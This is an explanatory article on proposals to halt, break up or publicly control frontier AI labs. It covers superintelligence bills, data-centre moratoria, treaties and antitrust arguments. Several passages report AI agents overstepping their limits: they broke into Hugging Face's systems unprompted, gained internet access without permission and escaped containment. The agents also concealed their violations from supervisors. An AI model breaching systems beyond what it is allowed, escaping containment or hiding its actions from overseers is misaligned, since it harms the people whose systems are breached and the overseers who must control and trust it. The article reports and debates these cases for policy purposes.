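# Dismantling or Restructuring the AI Industry: The Proposals, the Arguments and the Historical Precedents

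## The AI industry and the ways it could be stopped, split or taken over

Proposals to dismantle or restructure the AI industry would have governments stop the development of the most capable AI systems, divide the companies that build them, or bring those companies under public control. These companies are mainly the frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, known as frontier AI, and work on their successors. Most of the labs and most of the proposals are American. Some opponents of these measures would slow the labs by law but keep them intact, and others would not intervene.

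A lab trains a model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips to adjust a set of numbers, the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can then run the model. Almost all labs rely on outside suppliers for processing power, known as "compute", so a law aimed at either the labs or the suppliers affects both.

### The four layers

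The legal scholar Ganesh Sitaraman, in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, divides the supply chain into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications.

The chip layer has the fewest companies. ASML, a Dutch firm, is the only maker of the lithography machines that advanced chips require. TSMC of Taiwan dominates the manufacturing and Nvidia, an American company, the design. NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, roughly double the figure of a year earlier, with $107.6 billion of it from data centres. More than half of the data-centre money came from hyperscalers, the handful of companies that run the largest data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). (These are interim results, like the other quarterly and half-year figures below. US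 companies publish them ahead of the annual audit.)

Cloud companies fill warehouses with such chips and rent out the computing. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimates that the market came to $167.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Amazon Web Services had 26% of it, Microsoft Azure 19% and Google Cloud 16%. A year earlier, the shares were 29%, 20% and 13%, as Haranas (2026) reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, so the combined share of the three fell only from 62% to 61%. AI labs have also begun to sell cloud services themselves, and the ranking has two newcomers. SpaceX, which bought Elon Musk's lab xAI earlier in the year, has 3%, and Anthropic has 2%.

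Any law that stopped the building of larger models would affect data-centre spending and contracts far outside the labs. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the capital spending that four companies have planned for 2026 at $720–740 billion: about $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta, which builds mostly for its own use. These are company forecasts, but the four had already spent over $515 billion by the end of September, and they expect to spend more in 2027. Google alone has signed future purchase commitments of $924 billion. Investors have grown nervous even without such a law. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its market value in a day after its October results.

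In early 2025 Sitaraman named OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic as the leaders at the model layer, and judged that layer more competitive than chips or cloud. Anthropic now publishes accounts. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) relays company figures that put its revenue at $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $33.24 billion from January to September. OpenAI is still private, and outsiders know much less about it. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) repeats one unnamed source's statement to Reuters in October that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was $50 billion and was projected to be $70 billion at the end of 2026. The figure is unaudited, and OpenAI declined to comment on it. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four is about $68 billion, so the two companies may be of similar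 size, but the comparison is rough.

Most people use AI through applications such as the ChatGPT and Claude chatbots, coding tools, and AI features in office software. Sitaraman called this layer competitive, at least for the moment. It overlaps with the layer beneath it because the labs sell applications too. Claude Code, a programming tool, has driven much of Anthropic's growth.

Companies cross the other boundaries too. Issues in Science and Technology's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* points out that Google, Microsoft and Amazon each design chips, run a cloud, train models and sell applications, and that chip and cloud companies also own stakes in the independent labs. A legislator who wants to "break up AI" must first specify which parts to separate.

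### What each policy would do to a lab

Imagine a single lab. It has staff, chips, the weights of its newest model, paying customers and shareholders.

A **halt** stops frontier AI development, either temporarily (a moratorium) or permanently (a ban). A lab would keep its staff, its shareholders and, depending on the law, the customers of its existing model, but it could no longer use its chips to train a more capable one.

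A **break-up**, which lawyers call divestiture, is the forced division of a company into separately owned companies. An AI company's staff, chips and customers would be divided among two or more successors, and its shareholders would receive shares in them or the proceeds of a sale. Unlike a railway's track or an oil company's refineries, model weights can be copied, so every successor could take a complete set, and a careless break-up would turn one frontier lab into two.

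**Structural separation** is a standing rule that one company may not operate in two specified layers of an industry. If the imagined lab also ran a cloud business, it would have to sell or spin off one of the two. The staff, chips and customers of that business would go with it, and shareholders would end up with separate holdings or cash. The proposal in *Issues in Science and Technology* would separate cloud infrastructure from everything that runs on it. Amazon, Microsoft and Google would have to give up their cloud businesses, just as earlier American laws kept railways out of coal mining. Such a rule would affect a lab that owns no cloud mainly through its suppliers.

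**Public control** is government power over a company's decisions, through shares, board seats, legal orders or full ownership (nationalisation). The lab could keep its staff, chips, weights and customers while officials gained a say over what it trains and releases. Under nationalisation, the state would also replace the shareholders.

**Pacing** means deliberately slowing frontier development while the existing companies carry on. A lab would keep everything it has but take longer over each new model, at some cost to its shareholders if rivals did not slow down too. For example, on 30 November 2026 Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). It also announced an experimental rule that, after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using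 that model in research to make future models more capable. Both steps are voluntary, but most of the argument over pacing concerns what a law should require of every lab at once.

These policies can be combined. A government with a controlling stake in a lab could order it to halt development, and a separation rule could apply to labs whose pace of development is already limited. A halt or pacing would directly affect how capable AI becomes and how soon, while break-ups and separation rules would change who owns the systems and who profits from them. Public control could do either, depending on how officials used it. Whether break-ups and separation rules would make AI safer is a separate question.

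### Recursive self-improvement and superintelligence

Worries about monopoly would be enough to justify some of these measures. A halt needs a stronger reason, and its supporters usually base their case on two ideas.

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, with less and less human involvement. In its mildest form, engineers use an AI model to write code for the next model. In its most extreme form, a model builds better versions of itself without human guidance, and Anthropic offers its 14-day wait as a small first step towards preventing that. Business Standard describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude Mythos 5 design quantum circuits. The model proposed a design, an automated evaluator gave feedback, and the model tried again, with no person involved between rounds. Some of the results improved on published circuits by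 a factor of ten or more. The same process applied to AI training methods would be a modest form of recursive self-improvement.

METR, an independent group that measures what AI systems can do, found that Anthropic's systems were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and it named AI help in developing them as one factor. This is evidence that the loop has started to matter, but much weaker evidence that it can run without people, since people were still directing the work. Circuit design also suits a closed loop unusually well, because a machine can score each attempt.

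Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across most domains. Definitions in bills and public statements differ, and some require a far wider gap. In 2024 Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, described it as technology "orders of magnitude more intelligent than human beings on Earth". OODA Loop's *OpenAI begins training next AI model as it battles safety concerns* (2024) reports that she also said she would not call building it OpenAI's mission, although the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said a few months earlier that he spent half his time researching how to build it. By November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president were proposing limits on how far such systems may surpass people.

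Speed connects the two ideas. If each generation of AI shortens the work on the next, developers might go within months from a system that people can supervise to one that they can't, and legislatures seldom move that fast.

### How the question reached national politics

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. That year, agents from other labs also entered outside systems without authorisation.

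OpenAI's first pause followed in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after that. Besides Hugging Face, OpenAI was responding to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have hacking abilities that the company's safety rules class as critical.

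Then in September a research model gained limited internet access without OpenAI's permission, and the company paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents test its containment, and they found previously unknown ways out. The company says it fixed them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had not verified the repairs, and that their pilot review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. It also reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since it began reviewing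 its past records. These were not necessarily all break-ins, but they show that Hugging Face was not an isolated case. OpenAI also shelved a planned release over safety concerns.

So one company stopped twice in three months, though no law required it to, and decided for itself when to start again. People who trust the labs and people who don't can both cite this in support of their views.

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, selling shares at $83 that closed the first day at $97.17. Together with a private sale to chip and cloud companies, the offering raised more than $107 billion. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) calls the offering the biggest in history. At the closing price, Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion based on its outstanding shares, or $1.8 trillion including shares it may still have to issue. Press reports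 describe it as the first frontier lab to go public, which is true if one counts only companies whose main business is frontier AI, since Google has been public for two decades and SpaceX listed in June.

Anthropic's Nasdaq listing changes who would bear the cost of intervention. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) cites an analytics firm that expects index funds to buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. A halt, forced sale or takeover in 2025 would have hit founders, staff and venture investors. It would now also hit ordinary savers who hold index funds, including people who never chose to invest in an AI company.

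Also in November, Democrats made large gains in the midterm elections. Hostility to data centres arguably played a part, and calls in Washington for new restrictions on AI development grew louder.

### Five positions

People have taken five positions in response to these events. Some want governments to stop frontier development, for example through the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Others see concentrated private power as the main problem and would break the companies up or separate the industry's layers. A third group wants public ownership or control. A fourth, which includes many people inside the labs and many of their critics, wants laws that slow the companies without restructuring them. The fifth group is people who fear lost innovation or Chinese leadership more than they fear the labs, and they would leave the industry as it is.

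Part of the disagreement is about values, but much of it is about questions that evidence can help answer. What did earlier break-ups, state takeovers and moratoria achieve in other industries? Would a halt in one country hold while others kept building? Which institutions have the legal power to impose these measures? How much evidence of danger should a government have before it acts?

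## The case for stopping frontier development

People argued for limits on superintelligence long before anyone had a plausible way to build it. The wiki article *Superintelligence ban* traces the idea to early-2000s debates in which thinkers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that an AI able to improve itself might quickly escape human oversight. Supporters word the argument in different ways, but it usually runs like this:

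1. Developers cannot yet make systems far more capable than people safe.
2. Competition prevents any one company from stopping.
3. Failure could be irreversible.
4. So development must stop for everyone.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) makes this case in detail. Barnett and Scher, who both work at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, believe the field is on course to build superintelligence with little understanding of how it works and no reliable way to steer it. They expect that such a system would by default pursue goals that conflict with human interests, and they call extinction the likely result.

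Politicians who want a halt tend to cite this year's incidents instead. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, independent of Vermont, describes more than 1,000 OpenAI agents exchanging tens of thousands of messages before and during the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions and tried to hide it. The incident is good evidence that a leading lab can lose control of agents and fail to notice, but it is weaker evidence about superintelligence because the agents were only trying to get the answers to an assignment.

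On competition, supporters can quote the labs themselves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. A month later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, another release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites both remarks. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also each promised to stop or pause if their models became too capable for their safeguards, and Sanders's office complained in September that none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. The complaint was a little unfair to OpenAI, which had paused part of its training for two weeks in August, though one short pause at one company does little to rebut it.

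Supporters claim that the harm would be irreversible, so they don't have to show that disaster is likely. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who sees a 10 to 20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Hinton's figure is a personal judgement, and nobody has a tested method for estimating this risk. Still, even a much lower risk would be intolerable in most industries, and nobody would survive this accident to learn from it.

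Barnett and Scher conclude that the world should eventually halt frontier development until researchers have justified confidence that it can resume without catastrophic risk, which might take decades. First they would have governments build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical tools needed to stop AI development on demand. A government could want the switch without wanting to press it yet. They compare this plan with three others and rate the dangers of each:

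| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Authoritarian lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project to build advanced AI first | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of private labs | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are judgements by two people who already favoured a halt. The top row also seems to describe a world in which governments have agreed to stop, so it leaves out the risk that they try and fail. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that a halt would be difficult to implement, would delay AI's benefits and would not be a complete strategy, since somebody would still have to work out how to make AI safe.

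### Which premise each critic rejects

Those who want the United States to be the first to build advanced AI reject the claim about safety, at least in its strong form. Barnett and Scher base their description of such a project on the writings of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and of Amodei. On this view, a country with a big enough lead can use part of it to work on safety, with AI systems doing much of the research. A halt would give up both the lead and the best research tools. Barnett and Scher reply that the project would set off an arms race, in which nobody could risk giving up part of a lead to be cautious.

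Supporters of "defensive acceleration", an idea that Barnett and Scher credit to Vitalik Buterin, put more weight on recovering from failures. They would invest heavily in defensive technology so that society can withstand the misuse of powerful AI. If this worked, many failures would be survivable. Barnett and Scher doubt that it would work because some threats, such as biological weapons, look much easier to create than to defend against.

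Some advocates of a halt dispute the claim that competition prevents any one company from stopping. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, an essay discussed below, argues that a lab could stop alone and that its rivals might then be more willing to follow.

Others accept most of the premises but dispute the conclusion. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, describes a world in which countries hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, without any agreement to halt. Hassabis and Amodei made slowing down conditional on others doing the same, and the usual worry is that China would not. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders for taking superintelligence seriously but wants "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

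President Donald Trump rejects the conclusion without engaging much with the premises. He told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence and not "rein it in". Common Dreams, a progressive news site, concluded from his remarks that he did not know "superintelligence" had a technical meaning.

### From open letters to legislation

In March 2023 more than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers called on all labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly. The labs did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium.

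The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 was shorter and asked for more. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only with both broad scientific agreement that the work can proceed safely and under control and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories include Hinton and his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

Unlike the 2023 letter, the Statement has no time limit, but it is narrower because a lab could train a model more powerful than today's if the model fell short of superintelligence. Nobody knows in advance exactly how capable a new model will be, so a legislator who wants to enforce such a ban has to decide how far below superintelligence development should stop.

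### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause work on other advanced AI until a new federal department has written rules.

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence between their first summary and their release of 23 September. The summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by Sanders and Casar, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, covers AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains".

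The first wording arguably banned products already on sale, because a chatbot that writes, translates and programs as well as an ordinary person matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. The second wording is more lenient, but it is unclear by how much, because the release doesn't specify whether "human" means an average person or a leading expert, or how to count domains.

Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, however narrow its other abilities. In the summary, this includes "overthrowing or undermining" the US government, while the release includes only overthrowing it. A good propaganda tool could perhaps undermine a government, so the release covers much less.

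An earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), also defines superintelligence partly by comparison with human ability, but it adds further requirements, such as the ability to operate autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives. Under the Sanders and Casar definition, either cognitive superiority or the power to disempower humanity is enough.

Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. He told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement. However, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes self-modification as a warning sign for officials to watch for, which is much milder than a ban. If the ban is as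 absolute as Casar made it sound, it might already cover some frontier models, because the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to conceal what they were doing.

Stan reports that the pause applies to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. An advanced AI chip performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at full efficiency 10,000 chips would reach the threshold in about 12 days and 1,000 chips in about four months. A company far smaller than Google could therefore cross it. Because the threshold measures computation rather than ability, it would stop a large, mediocre model but permit a small, dangerous one. The precursor clause may be intended to cover small, dangerous models.

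The pause would begin at once and end when the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. A president who opposed the pause could end it quickly by filling the posts and issuing weak rules, and one who supported it could prolong it by leaving a few posts unfilled. After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department, and would have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public release. The ban on superintelligence would remain.

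A cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a board of scientific advisers, would monitor frontier systems from development onwards. It would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. If the department ever had to destroy a superintelligence, the ban would already have failed, and a system able to disempower humanity might be hard to delete. The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence.

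A person who violates or tries to circumvent the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

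Some people inside the labs want the bill to pass. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself. Scholz thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the current path. A few signatures are weak evidence of what most lab employees believe, but they show that some insiders share the fear. The report also said the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

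### What happens to a dissolved lab

Neither the summary nor the release explains what would happen to a lab's property if the government won an order to dissolve the lab for secretly training a model above the threshold during the pause. (Whether the government could lawfully dissolve it is a separate matter.) Ordinary company law would apply wherever the Act did not override it, so someone would sell the assets, pay the creditors and give shareholders whatever remained.

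The weights are the most urgent problem. The department would oversee the destruction of a superintelligence, but a model can violate the pause without being superintelligent. If the weights counted as an ordinary asset, an official would have to auction a model that the law forbade. Officials could destroy the weights instead, but they would first have to find every copy, including any on a cloud company's servers or an employee's drive.

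Chips are harder to hide and more awkward to destroy. Any chips the lab rented would stay with the cloud company, which could rent them to someone else, and any it owned would go to a buyer. During the pause, nobody could lawfully use the chips for a training run above the threshold, but they could still be used to train smaller models or serve customers. Afterwards, a surviving lab might use them to expand cheaply.

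The staff would leave with what they know. Those who took part in the illegal training might go to prison, but the rest could join a competitor, start a company or move abroad. The sponsors' two documents don't restrict where they may work, so if a government dissolved the most careless lab, its best engineers might move to the second most careless one.

Customers, most of whom had done nothing wrong, would lose the service, perhaps overnight. A business that has built software on the lab's existing models would have to switch suppliers and retest everything. A transition period would help, but the sponsors' documents don't mention one.

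Dissolution is therefore a poor way to get rid of an AI capability, but it makes more sense as a threat. Directors have a strong reason to obey a law that could dissolve their company, and if they obey, no one has to decide who gets the company's chips.

### Freezing the data centres

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would restrict how labs use their chips, while Sanders's earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214), would restrict growth in the supply of chips. Sanders introduced the moratorium bill in the Senate on 25 March 2026, after announcing the plan with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York.

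The bill would stop the construction or upgrading of AI data centres from the day it became law. A site counts as an AI data centre if companies use it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. A site also counts if its power capacity or peak load exceeds 20 megawatts and it has either liquid cooling or racks that can draw at least 20 kilowatts each. This second test does not mention AI, so it could cover a large scientific supercomputer.

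The moratorium would end only when Congress had passed one or more further laws, with a clause that expressly ends it. Those laws would have to ensure that:

- the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release
- the gains from AI benefit workers, with policies to prevent job losses and to share the companies' wealth
- new data centres don't raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, and create union jobs
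- affected communities can approve or reject a data centre

The list is long, and it may be impossible to ensure that AI causes no job losses. Opponents could reasonably call the moratorium indefinite. Supporters could answer that the industry has so far had no strong reason to help pass the laws, and that the moratorium gives it one.

The Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each data centre, on matters from water use to wages, and could issue subpoenas and carry out inspections. The bill would also ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Few countries, if any, have such laws, so the ban would probably apply to American allies as well as rivals.

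The bill would not be enough to stop frontier AI development, because existing data centres could keep running and a lab could use them to train a more capable model, especially if its researchers found more efficient methods. The moratorium would make development slower and more expensive. It would also harm ordinary users of cloud computing, who would compete with the labs for a fixed amount of capacity.

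### An agreement between governments

Neither bill could stop a lab in another country from building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues therefore drafted a treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), that major governments could adopt if they also came to fear superintelligence. The treaty has four main parts, and each compensates for a weakness in another.

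The agreement would centre on compute thresholds, which limit how many operations anyone may use to train a model. Governments would monitor data centres to enforce these limits. They would also track chips from production onwards, because a country could still build a secret data centre. The agreement would restrict some research as well, since a researcher might find a way to build a dangerous system within the limits.

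Restricting research is the most troubling of these. Inspectors can count chips and measure a building's electricity use, but researchers can develop ideas without either. To enforce the restriction, a government might have to watch researchers and suppress publications. Supporters can point out that governments already keep some weapons research secret, but AI research has many civilian uses, and the same discovery might both improve a medical tool and bring superintelligence closer.

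Scher and colleagues offer their text as an illustration and expect governments to negotiate their own, possibly as several agreements. They leave many details open, citing the precedent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which each country settles the specifics of inspection with the International Atomic Energy Agency. But AI chips resemble nuclear material, which is scarce and hard to make, only as long as frontier training needs so many of them. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that this could change.

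Sanders told the Associated Press that Trump could negotiate with Xi Jinping, as Ronald Reagan did with Mikhail Gorbachev during the Cold War. Casar said that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause until there is an agreement with China. The bill's sponsors would impose the pause first and negotiate afterwards.

### The argument that one lab should close

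*A frontier AI company should shut down* argues that one frontier lab, no matter which, should close without waiting for Congress or Beijing and announce that it fears its own product could end the human race. People at labs often reply that someone else would build the technology anyway. The essay questions this, arguing that politicians who had dismissed the warnings as marketing would find it hard to explain why a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars had given up its business out of fear. It adds that other labs would learn that stopping is possible.

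The essay concedes that one lab's closure probably wouldn't produce good laws or persuade the other labs. It argues only that closing would work better than racing ahead while doing some safety research on the side.

If the most careful lab closed, its safety research might end too. The essay proposes that the lab instead stop frontier development and spend all its remaining money on safety research and international coordination. Much of the research can use existing models, and the lab could negotiate access to its competitors' models for the work that some researchers say requires the newest ones.

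Readers raise better objections in their comments on the essay. A competitor could advertise that a rival had lost its nerve because AI had become so powerful, and invite customers and investors to switch. Employees could move to other labs. The US government might demand the weights, chips and research for national security and give them to another contractor. The first two objections fit the claim that competition prevents a lab from stopping. The third is a different problem, because the lab could stop but another contractor would continue developing its technology.

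Investors might also sue. The essay suggests that Anthropic could defend itself because it is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. One commenter suggested that any lab planning to sell shares to the public should first adopt safeguards that keep closure possible. Nobody in the discussion could name a company that had closed for a comparable reason.

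Several commenters prefer a partial version, in which a lab stops training more capable models but keeps selling the ones it has. This would keep staff employed and customers served, at least until rivals' models became much better. It would be a less dramatic warning, but a board might conceivably approve it.

### Shrinking the industry because of present harms

Some critics want a smaller AI industry whether or not superintelligence is possible. Dan McQuillan, a lecturer at Goldsmiths, University of London, calls for "decomputing", a retreat from large-scale computing that borrows from the degrowth movement. He objects to the social order that he thinks AI reinforces, in which institutions use opaque predictions to manage people and ration services. The journalist Karen Hao compares the leading labs to colonial empires in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). She describes companies that take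 data, land and water, and that pay workers in poorer countries very little to label disturbing material. She favours smaller AI systems built for specific tasks.

This case needs none of the premises about superintelligence. Its main concerns are labour, the environment and democracy, and S. 4214 covers all three.

The evidence on labour in the bill's findings is mostly predictions. Amodei predicts that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has said that most white-collar tasks will be automated within 12 to 18 months. Executives who sell AI benefit when people believe it can replace workers, so their forecasts are poor evidence of harm. Reports such as Hao's, on the pay for labelling work and its effects on workers, describe what has already happened.

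The resources that data centres use are easier to measure. According to the bill's findings, a data centre that Meta is building in Louisiana will use three times as much electricity as the city of New Orleans. In a poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center and the University of Chicago, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. The poll measures concern, but the actual damage at each site depends on its power source, cooling system and local water supply.

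Critics fear that a handful of rich companies will gain too much influence over voters and governments. Sanders accuses the AI giants of spending tens of millions of dollars on the midterm elections. The findings in S. 4214 also quote Larry Ellison, founder of the software company Oracle, who predicted constant AI surveillance that would keep citizens on "their best behavior".

One reply is that narrower laws could deal with these harms. Governments can raise wages, limit pollution, regulate surveillance and cap political donations without shrinking a whole industry. S. 4214 is partly consistent with this view, because it would allow construction to resume once Congress had passed protections. McQuillan, however, regards the harm as part of large-scale AI itself, so cleaner power and better contracts would not answer his main objection.

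The two campaigns are allies on data centres but have different goals. A halt on frontier training would satisfy many people who fear extinction, but it would leave every existing data centre, labelling contract and surveillance system in place. Labs might even use the chips freed by the halt to sell more of their current models. Someone who wants to decompute would close some of those data centres, and might not care much whether the remaining models were the most capable in the world.

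## The case for breaking up AI companies

People who want to break up the AI companies usually object to how few companies own the large data centres and models, rather than to their size. The law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) give the fullest version of the argument in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. They compare AI with railways and telephone networks, where a company that controlled something everyone needed could decide who else stayed in business.

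### Power over rivals

Because so few companies supply chips and cloud computing, a new lab has little choice of supplier, and the suppliers can charge more. Narechania and Sitaraman cite margins of about 30% at Amazon's cloud business, and say that many customers stay because moving is difficult, even though they would save money by running their own computers. Suppliers can also choose whom to serve first. During chip shortages, TSMC gave Apple priority over companies that needed chips for PCs and network equipment.

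The bigger worry is a supplier that competes with its own customers. A cloud company that also trains models could give its own lab cheaper computing. A lab that also sells applications could keep its newest model for them and make other developers wait. A supplier could also copy what its customers make, as Amazon arguably did in 2019 when it launched a database service based on MongoDB, an open-source product. Venture capitalists speak of a "kill zone" around dominant companies, where they won't fund a start-up because they expect the dominant company to copy or crush it.

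Openly released models would not solve this, because they still need chips and usually a cloud to run on. Dependence on a few suppliers also makes failures spread further. One cloud outage could stop dozens of AI services, and if every hospital relied on the same flawed diagnostic model, they would all make the same mistakes.

Events since 2024 support the argument only in part. The cloud giants did not keep OpenAI and Anthropic small, and investors now value Anthropic at more than $1 trillion. But both labs grew with money and computing power from the companies that had the most reason to fear them.

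Narechania and Sitaraman also think that economic power turns into political power. Large companies lobby on tax and labour law as well as on rules for their own products, and if a few models answer most people's questions, their owners can influence what the public talks about. Regulation alone does little to limit this power, since the companies can use it to delay or weaken the rules. But a break-up might do less than its supporters hope. On Synergy's estimates, Google Cloud would have sales of about $27 billion a quarter as a separate company, and the successors of a divided company can still lobby through one trade association.

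### Why not just sue?

American competition law already forbids monopolisation, and a court that finds a violation can order a company to sell part of its business. Narechania and Sitaraman would keep such lawsuits but don't want to rely on them, partly because the Supreme Court has made several kinds of case hard to win:

- A company that sells below cost to drive out a rival is safe unless the plaintiff shows that it could probably recover its losses later.
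- AT&T sold network access to rival internet providers at a high wholesale price while selling its own service cheaply to the public. The Court found nothing unlawful, because AT&T had no duty to deal with those rivals at all.
- Lower courts have sometimes made a monopolist share a facility that competitors need and can't duplicate. The Supreme Court has neither adopted nor rejected this doctrine, and has said that forced sharing may discourage investment.

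Lawsuits are also slow. Each one deals with one company's past behaviour, and by the time a judge rules, customers may be locked in and competitors gone. A lab that relies on a cloud company will hesitate to sue it. Judges know less about chips than a specialist agency would, and precedents are hard to revise when the technology changes.

Narechania and Sitaraman dispute the usual argument for waiting, which is that AI changes too fast for anyone to write sensible rules. They cite the Collingridge dilemma, in which regulators know too little about a technology to control it early on, and the industry is too powerful to control later. They add that AI products change quickly but the supply chain does not.

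Only part of that last claim still holds. Chips and cloud remain concentrated, but Anthropic and SpaceX have entered the cloud market since the article appeared, so a rule written in 2024 for three cloud companies would now also apply to two labs. As the article acknowledges, a badly designed rule could protect the largest companies by making entry more expensive.

### Money that comes back

If a cloud company pays a lab $1 billion for shares and the lab agrees to spend $800 million of it on that company's cloud, the $800 million comes back as revenue. The cloud company has then bought $1 billion of shares for $200 million in cash plus the cost of the computing. If a later investor pays a higher price for the lab's shares, the cloud company can record a profit on its stake without selling any of it.

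In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of two federal agencies that enforce competition law, ordered five companies to hand over details of deals like this. A year later its staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), which examines Microsoft's investment in OpenAI ($13.75 billion, according to public reports) and the investments in Anthropic by Amazon ($8 billion) and Google ($2.55 billion).

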